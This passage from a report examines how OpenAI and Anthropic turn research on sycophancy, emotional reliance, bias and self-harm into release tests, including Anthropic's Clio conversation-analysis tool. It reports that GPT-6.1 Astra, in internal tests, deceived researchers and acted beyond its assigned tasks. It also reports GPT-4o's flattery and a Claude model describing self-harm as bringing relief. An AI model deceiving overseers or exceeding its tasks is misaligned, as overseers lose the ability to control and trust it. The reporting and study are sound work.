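| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

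None of the checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, and a month earlier had published evidence on dependence from almost a thousand people, but the company said this work "[hadn't] yet become part of the deployment process". This is an unusually clear admission that the research was separate from release testing.

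OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold the update back. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a particularly poor safeguard against sycophancy because people tend to like flattery, and the trial measured approval, which the training had already rewarded too much.

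The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test compares two versions of a product on different users.) It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

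The promise changed who could stop a release, because the testers who had sensed a problem in April would now have a formal basis for objecting. But OpenAI did not specify how sycophantic a model would have to be to be blocked, or who would decide, so reviewers could hear the same objection again and launch anyway.

### Lawsuits, regulators and a new test

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion-style chatbots on children and teenagers.

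In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations. It had found that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations. It then announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a model that reasons before answering, and it added protections for teenagers. In October, it retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians.

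OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) included the company's first estimates of how many people were affected. In a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

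Such estimates are sensitive to small errors because the conversations are so rare. If one user in a thousand is unhealthily attached and the software finds them all, but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, about half of its flags will be false alarms. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warned that its figures might change a lot.

To test emotional reliance, OpenAI used more than 1,000 difficult conversations and had software check whether ChatGPT's replies followed a written guide. If someone says they prefer talking to AI, for example, ChatGPT should be friendly but encourage them to spend time with other people. OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of cases and the October version in 97.6%. Clinicians found a smaller improvement in a separate comparison, in which GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies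 than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging mental health replies.

On 27 October, seven months after its studies with MIT, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases.

The timing suggests that legal pressure played a part, though in its October announcement OpenAI credits clinicians and does not mention the Raine lawsuit or the FTC. In May, before the lawsuit and the FTC's order, the company had already promised to give emotional uses of ChatGPT more attention in its safety work. The lawsuit and the order probably made that work more urgent and directed more of it towards teenagers.

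The FTC opened a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency was using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. That power could apply to promises like the one OpenAI made in May 2025, because a company that misdescribes its safety checks may be deceiving its customers. The investigation began too late to have prompted the 2025 tests, and there is no public sign yet that it has changed a release.

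### When the scores went down

OpenAI has published emotional-reliance scores with several models since October 2025. The table gives the share of acceptable replies for each new model and the model OpenAI compared it with.

| Date | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, August version: 50.7% | GPT-5, October version: 97.6% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version: 98.6% | GPT-5.1 Instant: 94.5% |
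| November 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking: 81.2% | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 78.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 99.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant: 96.3% |

Only the scores within a row are comparable, because OpenAI keeps changing the tests. The test conversations are also deliberately hard, so ChatGPT fails much less often in ordinary use.

The first models OpenAI put through the new test at launch came out on 12 November, sixteen days after it announced the test. GPT-5.1 Instant gave unacceptable replies on emotional reliance 5.5% of the time, up from 1.4%, and it also did worse on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls the declines slight. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate.

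There was a case for launching GPT-5.1 despite the lower test scores. GPT-5.1 Instant still scored far better than the version of GPT-5 in use in August. In a small trial with real users, it seemed to do somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the evidence was weak. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor in the same trial. Still, the test had found a possible problem before launch, as OpenAI intended, and the company had set no limit that would have required a delay.

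The November scores also raise doubts about OpenAI's safeguard of sending distressed users to GPT-5 Thinking. On mental health, OpenAI scored GPT-5 Thinking at 46.6%, and GPT-5 Instant at 25.1% for the August version and 94.4% for the October version. By this measure, the safeguard would have helped in September but made matters worse after the October update.

By May 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who adapt to the model's replies, which is a better way to find problems that build up over a long conversation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the share of unacceptable replies on emotional reliance rises from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reported that the change was not statistically significant, that a trial with real users had shown no increase, and that it would look into why the two methods gave different results.

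The same card shows that OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities differently from emotional reliance, where a worse score led to more monitoring. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models that the company treated as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so its catastrophic-risk framework required extra safeguards.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance among six areas tested for users under 18, and Astra improved on the previous model in all six. OpenAI had also built protections for teenagers into post-training, so concern about dependence now influenced how the model was trained. But the *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's list of the seven most important safety points about the launch, does not mention emotional reliance.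 Most of the points concern cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation by users, and whether Astra stays within its instructions.

These scores all measure ChatGPT's replies, whereas the trial with MIT measured whether users became lonelier or more dependent. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no improvement in that model's mental health scores and pointed out that they measure only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy. A chatbot could recommend human company in every conversation, and someone could still spend three hours of an evening talking to it. In 2025, Phang and colleagues asked whether researchers could find a test of single conversations that predicts long-term effects on people. Until someone does, a score of 97% is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's users are well, though it is good evidence that the model follows OpenAI's guide.

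A four-week trial is too slow to run before every release at a company that may release several models in a season. OpenAI could run one on a major model every year and check whether the quick test scores predict the results. It has also continued to work on safeguards outside the model. One, introduced in 2026, carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests, it improved GPT-5.5 Instant's handling of suicide and self-harm cases by 39%.

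### A model stopped before launch

OpenAI did hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. It confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which had been due to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which made those faults more dangerous.

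In April 2025 OpenAI had overruled its testers because users liked the new model. This time it gave up a more capable product because of what its staff had found before any customer used it. In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a possible reason to block a launch. This case shows that the company can keep that promise, though the case concerns a loss of human control, which is also a catastrophic risk.

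Shortly before, OpenAI had begun requiring its Astra models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, before they could be used even inside the company. It did so because Astra could carry out cyberattacks. A model that can break into well-protected systems and ignores its instructions could quickly do enormous damage, whereas emotional dependence develops slowly and OpenAI can try to correct a model's behaviour after launch. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been easier because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month.

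OpenAI is not known to have held back a model before launch because it might harm users' wellbeing. The nearest case is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew only after releasing it. OpenAI may have discarded versions during training because they scored badly on emotional reliance, but outsiders would not necessarily hear about it.

OpenAI could set a limit before its measurements are perfect. For example, it could refuse to release a model that does worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor by a statistically significant margin. But GPT-5.5 Instant would have passed under that rule, because OpenAI's test could not distinguish a sevenfold rise in unacceptable replies from chance. The limit would therefore also need a larger test.

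## Anthropic's analysis of real conversations and its use in safeguards

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team built a tool to learn what people do with the company's model, Claude, without knowing in advance what to look for. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, searched three million ChatGPT conversations for 25 signs of emotional use that they had chosen beforehand. Anthropic's tool also helped the staff who enforce the company's rules find abuse that their existing systems had missed.

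### The Societal Impacts team

Deep Ganguli was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2020, when OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 convinced him that he should help guide the technology. His friend Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later recruited him. Ganguli was at first the team's only member, while Anthropic was still purely a research lab, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the team in The Verge (Field, 2025). Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. By December 2025 the team had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000.

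Ganguli sees the team's job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI and reporting them to Anthropic's leaders and the public. The team has studied bias, Claude's values, emotional dependence and the economy. According to Field, OpenAI and Meta have no directly equivalent team.

Ganguli met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and they often discussed how the research could do more to improve Anthropic's products. He did not speak regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. Executives rarely assigned projects, which left the team free to choose its own questions but also made it easier for leaders to overlook its work. Ganguli told Field that the company's leaders had always supported him. But the team's work needs Anthropic's approval, and most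 members wanted the company to use their research more in its models and products.

In March 2026 the team became part of the new Anthropic Institute, which launched on the 11th (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). The institute also includes the company's economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the institute and so is responsible for research on both societal harm and dangerous capabilities. The institute's main purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic is learning. Anthropic promised that the findings would inform how the company acts, but did not give the institute a role in approving releases.

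Civic Tech Field Guide's May 2026 directory entry, *Anthropic Societal Impacts team*, describes a research group that works closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams. Anthropic now gives the team a broader mandate, which includes changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. The mandate only shows what Anthropic intends, so what happened to the team's best-known tool is better evidence of its influence.

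### One conversation's path through Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) introduced a system that sorts large numbers of conversations by subject without anyone reading them. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

Suppose Rosa owns a bakery called Luna with six employees. She asks Claude, in Spanish, for a letter telling her baker Tomás that she is cutting his Saturday shift. Then she asks for a kinder version.

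1. **Extracting attributes.** Software counts the messages. Claude identifies the language and summarises the task, with instructions to leave out private details: "The user wants help writing a letter to an employee about reduced hours."
2. **Grouping.** Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups, often thousands of them. It assigns each summary to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. Rosa's summary joins others about shifts and pay, in several languages.
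3. **Removing small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. If Rosa's summary had landed in a group with only three other bakery owners, no analyst would see that group.
4. **Describing the groups.** Claude reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title, such as "Write letters to staff about working conditions", again without private details. A model then checks each description and removes the group if it finds anything private.
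5. **Building a hierarchy.** Claude places the groups under broader headings. Rosa's might go under "Write workplace correspondence", and that under "Business communication".

An analyst can view the headings as a map or a tree and colour them by language or another attribute. She might learn that many letters about shifts are in Spanish, but nothing about the individuals involved. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at late-2024 prices.

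### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on assigned subjects in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Some of those subjects overlapped, and Claude's reluctance to write about them probably made the test data worse, but Clio may also be less reliable on the conversations that matter most for safety.

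Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some requests out.

To check privacy, the team used a model to rate text from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A person's full name would score 1, and the name of a bakery 2. A score of 3, for details that fit several thousand people, was acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% scored below 3. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and every final description of a group of conversations scored 4 or 5.

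An AI model did both the redacting and the rating, which weakens this test because both steps could miss the same kind of detail. The rater was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but Tamkin and colleagues had made the unsafe ones by adding fictional private details to safe text. They acknowledged that failures at different stages might be related.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar tool based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

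### Abuse that the existing systems missed

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff need to identify an account before they can ban it, but these changes mean that the privacy results above do not apply to safety investigations.

Anthropic already had classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations, but some abuse is visible only across many conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked like ordinary marketing and broke no rule. Clio grouped the requests together, and staff who investigated found a coordinated network producing spam and removed it. They also removed accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and others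 that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these accounts varied their wording enough to escape a simple search for repeated text.

Tamkin and colleagues then used Clio to check the classifiers. They took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude score how concerning each was. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers may have made mistakes.

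| Type of conversation | Possible mistake by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed, though Anthropic's rules forbid them |
| Novels with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged only 60% |
| Role-play without limits on sensitive themes | Flagged only 31% |
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged wrongly, perhaps because they contain personal details |
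| Programming questions related to security | Flagged wrongly in several groups |
| Combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged wrongly |

The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct. In a check of 200 conversations, those scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, which is good but leaves room for error. A missed flag also does not mean that Claude wrote the forbidden material, since it may have refused.

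Anthropic also used Clio when it thought unexpected uses of Claude were likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff used Clio to analyze conversations involving this ability, so they could refine the safeguards and find accounts that were breaking Anthropic's rules. Before that year's US elections, the Societal Impacts team ran regular Clio analyses for the safety staff, who used them to set priorities. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed involved ordinary campaign material, which it prohibits.

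### What changed

The Clio findings led Anthropic to step up its detection of coordinated misuse, according to Field. Miles McCain, who built the tool, told her it became an important part of the company's safety monitoring. By late 2025 teams across Anthropic were using it, partly to see how well safeguards and training were working. When researchers using the tool find violations of Anthropic's rules, the company now sends the aggregated data to the Safeguards team as standard practice.

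This is a clear case of integration. Societal researchers found a problem, and the people who could act on it heard about it, banned accounts and changed how they monitor misuse. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that their findings could also help improve the classifiers, but they did not publish new flag rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 31% rate for role-play went up.

The analysis influenced enforcement after launch, though, not release decisions. Anthropic had already released the computer-use feature when staff began studying how people used it. Most of the reported cases also involved users breaking rules, and staff can deal with those users by closing their accounts. But if thousands of people ask Claude whether to leave their husbands and it gives them all overconfident advice, no user has broken a rule. Clio might reveal the pattern, but Anthropic would have to retrain Claude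 or change the product to fix it.

Clio is poorly suited to detecting some catastrophic risks. It groups similar conversations, and one person seeking help with a pathogen may not resemble anyone else closely enough to form a visible group. Clio also covers only the conversation itself, so it cannot show what users do afterward.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined agents, AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. A capability test can show how long a task an agent can complete, but not how closely people supervise the agent. The study used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude.

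Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest ones were growing quickly. One stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and longer than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic suggests that regular users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

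New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step and instead watch for problems. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and some interruptions happened only because Claude was slow.

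Of the actions taken by customers' agents, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably lower. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from exercises, and believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

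Anthropic concluded that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from not having such a rule, but the argument is reasonable, since someone who has to approve 200 small edits will probably stop reading them. The study shows that experienced users intervene, but it did not measure whether they catch important mistakes.

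The research is directly relevant to loss of control, a catastrophic risk, and uses the methods of the human interaction layer in Google DeepMind's 2023 framework. Its effect inside Anthropic is less clear, because the company did not name a safeguard or release that the study had changed. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear, and Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic did not present this training as a result of the study. The clearest follow-up was a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

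### Three outside groups study Claude's users

Anthropic's staff chose the questions for all of this work. In 2026 the company let three outside groups choose their own: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, which evaluates frontier models. It published the results in August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

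Each research team wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user. The teams tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May for each team. The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

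The Stanford lab found that over half of the conversations involved giving Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford lab's early results linked warmth from Claude with more positive users, and refusals with users who pushed back. These are correlations, and a cheerful user may also draw warmer replies. METR's preliminary analysis indicated that newer models save programmers more time.

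### Who controls the data

Anthropic kept a lot of control over the arrangement. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and had the final say on which data to share. In each study, it altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups of conversations, covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, because their descriptions revealed how people had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford lab's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

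The contracts protected the researchers' independence. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic released the same aggregated data publicly.

Anthropic keeps the conversations themselves private mainly because they can contain details of a bankruptcy or an illness. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data it planned to publish. They identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because it exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. It also judged it impractical for an attacker to expose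 someone else's conversations by planting their own, because outsiders learn a study's dates and questions only afterwards.

Privacy is a good reason to keep raw conversations on Anthropic's servers, but not a reason for Anthropic to choose the researchers or have the final say on what to remove. An independent panel could make both decisions without giving the researchers any conversations to read.

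The privacy rules also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over many weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading groupings when Anthropic ran them on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic also warned its partners that Claude tends to exaggerate problems. If a question requires Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one, and it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advised against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommended questions with fixed answers instead.

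That is sound advice, but it limits what an outside critic can prove. The accuracy tests from 2024 covered only the subject of a conversation, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings, which the Oxford lab was studying. METR could compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with times from an earlier study of developers, and found that they were correlated. Anthropic could ask users for permission to show their conversations to researchers, who could then check a sample of Claude's judgements about feelings.

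The pilot also left out business customers. If an employer used Claude to screen job applicants, none of the three groups could have studied how Claude treated the applicants, who might never know that it had read their CVs.

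## Anthropic's studies of bias, values and dependence, and where they enter a release

Clio mainly exposed users who broke Anthropic's rules. Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 instead examined Claude's own behaviour, such as whether it treats loan applicants unfairly or encourages people to stop thinking for themselves. Only one is known to have changed how Anthropic trained Claude, and most of the bias and wellbeing tests the company runs before a release did not come from these studies.

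### Discrimination, and a constitution from the public

In December 2023 Alex Tamkin, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They tested whether Claude 2.0 would treat people differently if a bank, landlord or insurer asked it to make decisions. With a language model's help, they wrote 70 scenarios that each ended in a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" was always good for the applicant. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they replaced the stated race and gender with a name that suggested both.

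The researchers compared how readily Claude said yes to each group with how readily it said yes to a 60-year-old white man. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people from racial minorities, and was less favourable to applicants over 60. The effects were generally smaller when the prompt gave only a name.

The team then tried adding sentences to the prompts. Telling Claude that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to decide as if it had never seen the applicant's race, age and gender, removed most of the difference. Claude's decisions otherwise stayed close to the original ones. A bank could copy those sentences into its own software, but it would first have to know about the problem. The researchers also stressed that they did not endorse using language models to make such decisions automatically.

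Anthropic published the prompts so that others could run the test. There is no public sign that it retrained Claude because of the results. The test is not among the three bias and integrity tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, but nothing public connects them to this study.

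Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff wrote the original. For the other 2023 study, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another. Participants voted on one another's statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

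The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each set of principles. The two models were about equally good at language and maths tasks, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test that Google also used on Gemini.

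In March 2024, Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 documentation that it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. The effect on training is traceable but small, since Anthropic took one principle and kept control of the rest. Any further effect is hard to trace because in January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have, and readers can no longer match a single line to a public vote.

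### Values and judgement in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, published in April 2025, Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues used Clio to study what Claude did with real users, which neither of the 2023 studies had done. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and set aside the purely factual ones, which left about 308,000. A model then identified the values that Claude's replies expressed. For instance, if a new father asked how to put his baby to sleep, Claude might stress caution or convenience.

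The team found 3,307 different values, most of them ordinary ones such as professionalism and clarity. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3%. A few small groups of conversations showed values that Anthropic had tried to train out, such as dominance and amorality. The researchers suspected that the users in these conversations had got around Claude's safeguards, and suggested that the method could help find such cases.

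The 28% is difficult to judge because Claude may have been agreeing with reasonable people or flattering them. A Claude model also did the labelling, and might have been biased towards finding the values it was trained to have. More importantly for releases, the method needs a very large number of real conversations, so Anthropic cannot use it on a model that nobody has used yet. No training change or recurring test is known to have come from this work.

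*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, is the most worrying of the four studies. It looked for conversations that could leave users with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Suppose Nadia quarrels with her sister and asks Claude about it. Claude could distort her view of reality by confirming, on her word alone, that her sister is plotting against her. It could distort her values by calling her sister toxic without asking what Nadia cares about. It could distort her actions if it wrote a message ending the relationship and Nadia sent it unchanged.

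The researchers examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. These figures describe potential harm. The software could detect that Claude wrote Nadia's message, but usually not whether she sent it or regretted it.

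Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so training on their ratings would reward these answers, as it did with GPT-4o. The problem had become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why. They argued that making Claude less sycophantic would help but not be enough, since many users ask it to decide for them. They pointed out that safeguards that check one exchange at a time can miss a pattern that develops over weeks.

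Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, so the finding could easily reach people who work on safeguards, but no safeguard, training change or release test can be publicly traced to it. Anthropic makes a general promise to act on the Societal Impacts team's findings but gives no example alongside it. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic gives a different reason for continuing to research how people relate to AI: it publishes the results to keep policymakers informed. The research may serve both purposes, but only the publication is easy to check.

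### What Anthropic tests before a release

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The table shows the model's scores on the main tests for bias and wellbeing, all without the system prompt that Anthropic adds in its claude.ai app.

| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, on 150 topics | Equal treatment in 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5 |
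| Demographic bias | BBQ | 100% correct when the facts don't settle the answer, 89.9% when they do |
| Elections | 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, plus long conversations | Safe answers to 99.67% of harmful requests; 90% of long conversations handled well |
| Suicide and self-harm | Single requests and long conversations | Safe answers to 99.3% of risky requests; 60% of long conversations handled well |
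| Eating disorders | Single requests, plus a staff review of long conversations | Safe answers to 95.69% of risky requests |
| Child safety | Single requests and long conversations | Safe answers to 99.9% of harmful requests; 84% of long conversations handled well |

Anthropic repeats these tests from one model to the next. It covered five of the six subjects when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and had added the sixth, elections, by June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed comparably to Opus 5 on child safety and mental health and was slightly more even-handed.

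Repeating a test can reveal a decline, but it can also keep the test in use after it has stopped being informative. One BBQ question describes two organisers of a book club, aged 78 and 22, and asks which was forgetful. Without further information the right answer is "unknown", and recent Claude models almost always give it. When extra details identify the forgetful person, the models are very slightly more reluctant to name someone if that would confirm a stereotype. A model that answers the book club question perfectly might still treat a 78-year-old more harshly when deciding on a loan, which is the kind of decision the 2023 study examined.

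Anthropic has done more to act on political even-handedness than on any of the four studies. It trains Claude to be even-handed, tells it to be so in the app's system prompt, scores it on this before release, and has published the test for anyone to run on other models. The test's grader compares pairs of answers, so Claude loses marks if it writes a funny story mocking one party's tax plan and a dull, hedged one about the other's, even though neither story is false. Anthropic published the method in November 2025, when, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic also supplies Claude to all three branches of the US government. An accusation of political bias could lose it customers, though it may well have cared about fairness to both sides anyway. It faced no comparable pressure over bias against people in their seventies.

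Anthropic publishes no separate score for emotional dependence or weakened judgement, although its own researchers had measured the underlying problem in more than a million conversations. OpenAI does publish a score for emotional reliance. The nearest evidence from Anthropic comes from staff who reviewed long conversations about eating disorders. They found that the new model was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise that it would always be available or to offer itself as a confidant. They considered this an improvement because it might encourage people to look for other support. Separate alignment tests, in which a model plays many kinds of user, may also detect flattery.

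### A self-harm test that changed the product

One societal test did have a visible effect before a launch. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with the problem, and the company was working on a training fix for later models.

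The same area was a problem again in September, when Anthropic's policy experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes told distressed users that self-harm can bring relief or help regulate difficult emotions. The replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human help, but Anthropic considered the statements undesirable in any setting. Before the launch, staff added a system prompt instruction that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even if the user says so first. The company reported that this partly solved the problem.

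Someone measured a harm before release, the result reached people who could act, and they changed the product. On claude.ai, the model handled 94% of the long self-harm conversations well, compared with 60% without the system prompt. That difference comes from the whole prompt, most of which predates the September addition.

The repair does not automatically protect everyone who uses the model. A small company building a counselling app on Claude, for example, would get the model without claude.ai's instructions and have to write its own. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections, but a developer who has never read the system card may not know that any are missing. On claude.ai, Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for signs of distress, and offers users support through ThroughLine, a partner that covers more than 170 countries.

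It is also unclear whether training has improved the models' responses since June. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 60% on long conversations and Mythos 5 scored 54%, but each figure has a 14-point margin of error, so the gain could be chance. Reviewers did credit Fable 5.1 with asking more often whether someone was having suicidal thoughts, and with less often suggesting substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, whose use clinicians dispute.

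The timing of the tests may explain why Anthropic used the system prompt. It ran the reported bias and wellbeing tests on the final model, after training. For biological weapons, it tested several versions during training, including one without the usual safety training. The company may well run wellbeing tests earlier too and leave them out of the card. If it does not, its testers discover a problem when an instruction is nearly the only thing they can still change.

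### When a result requires safeguards

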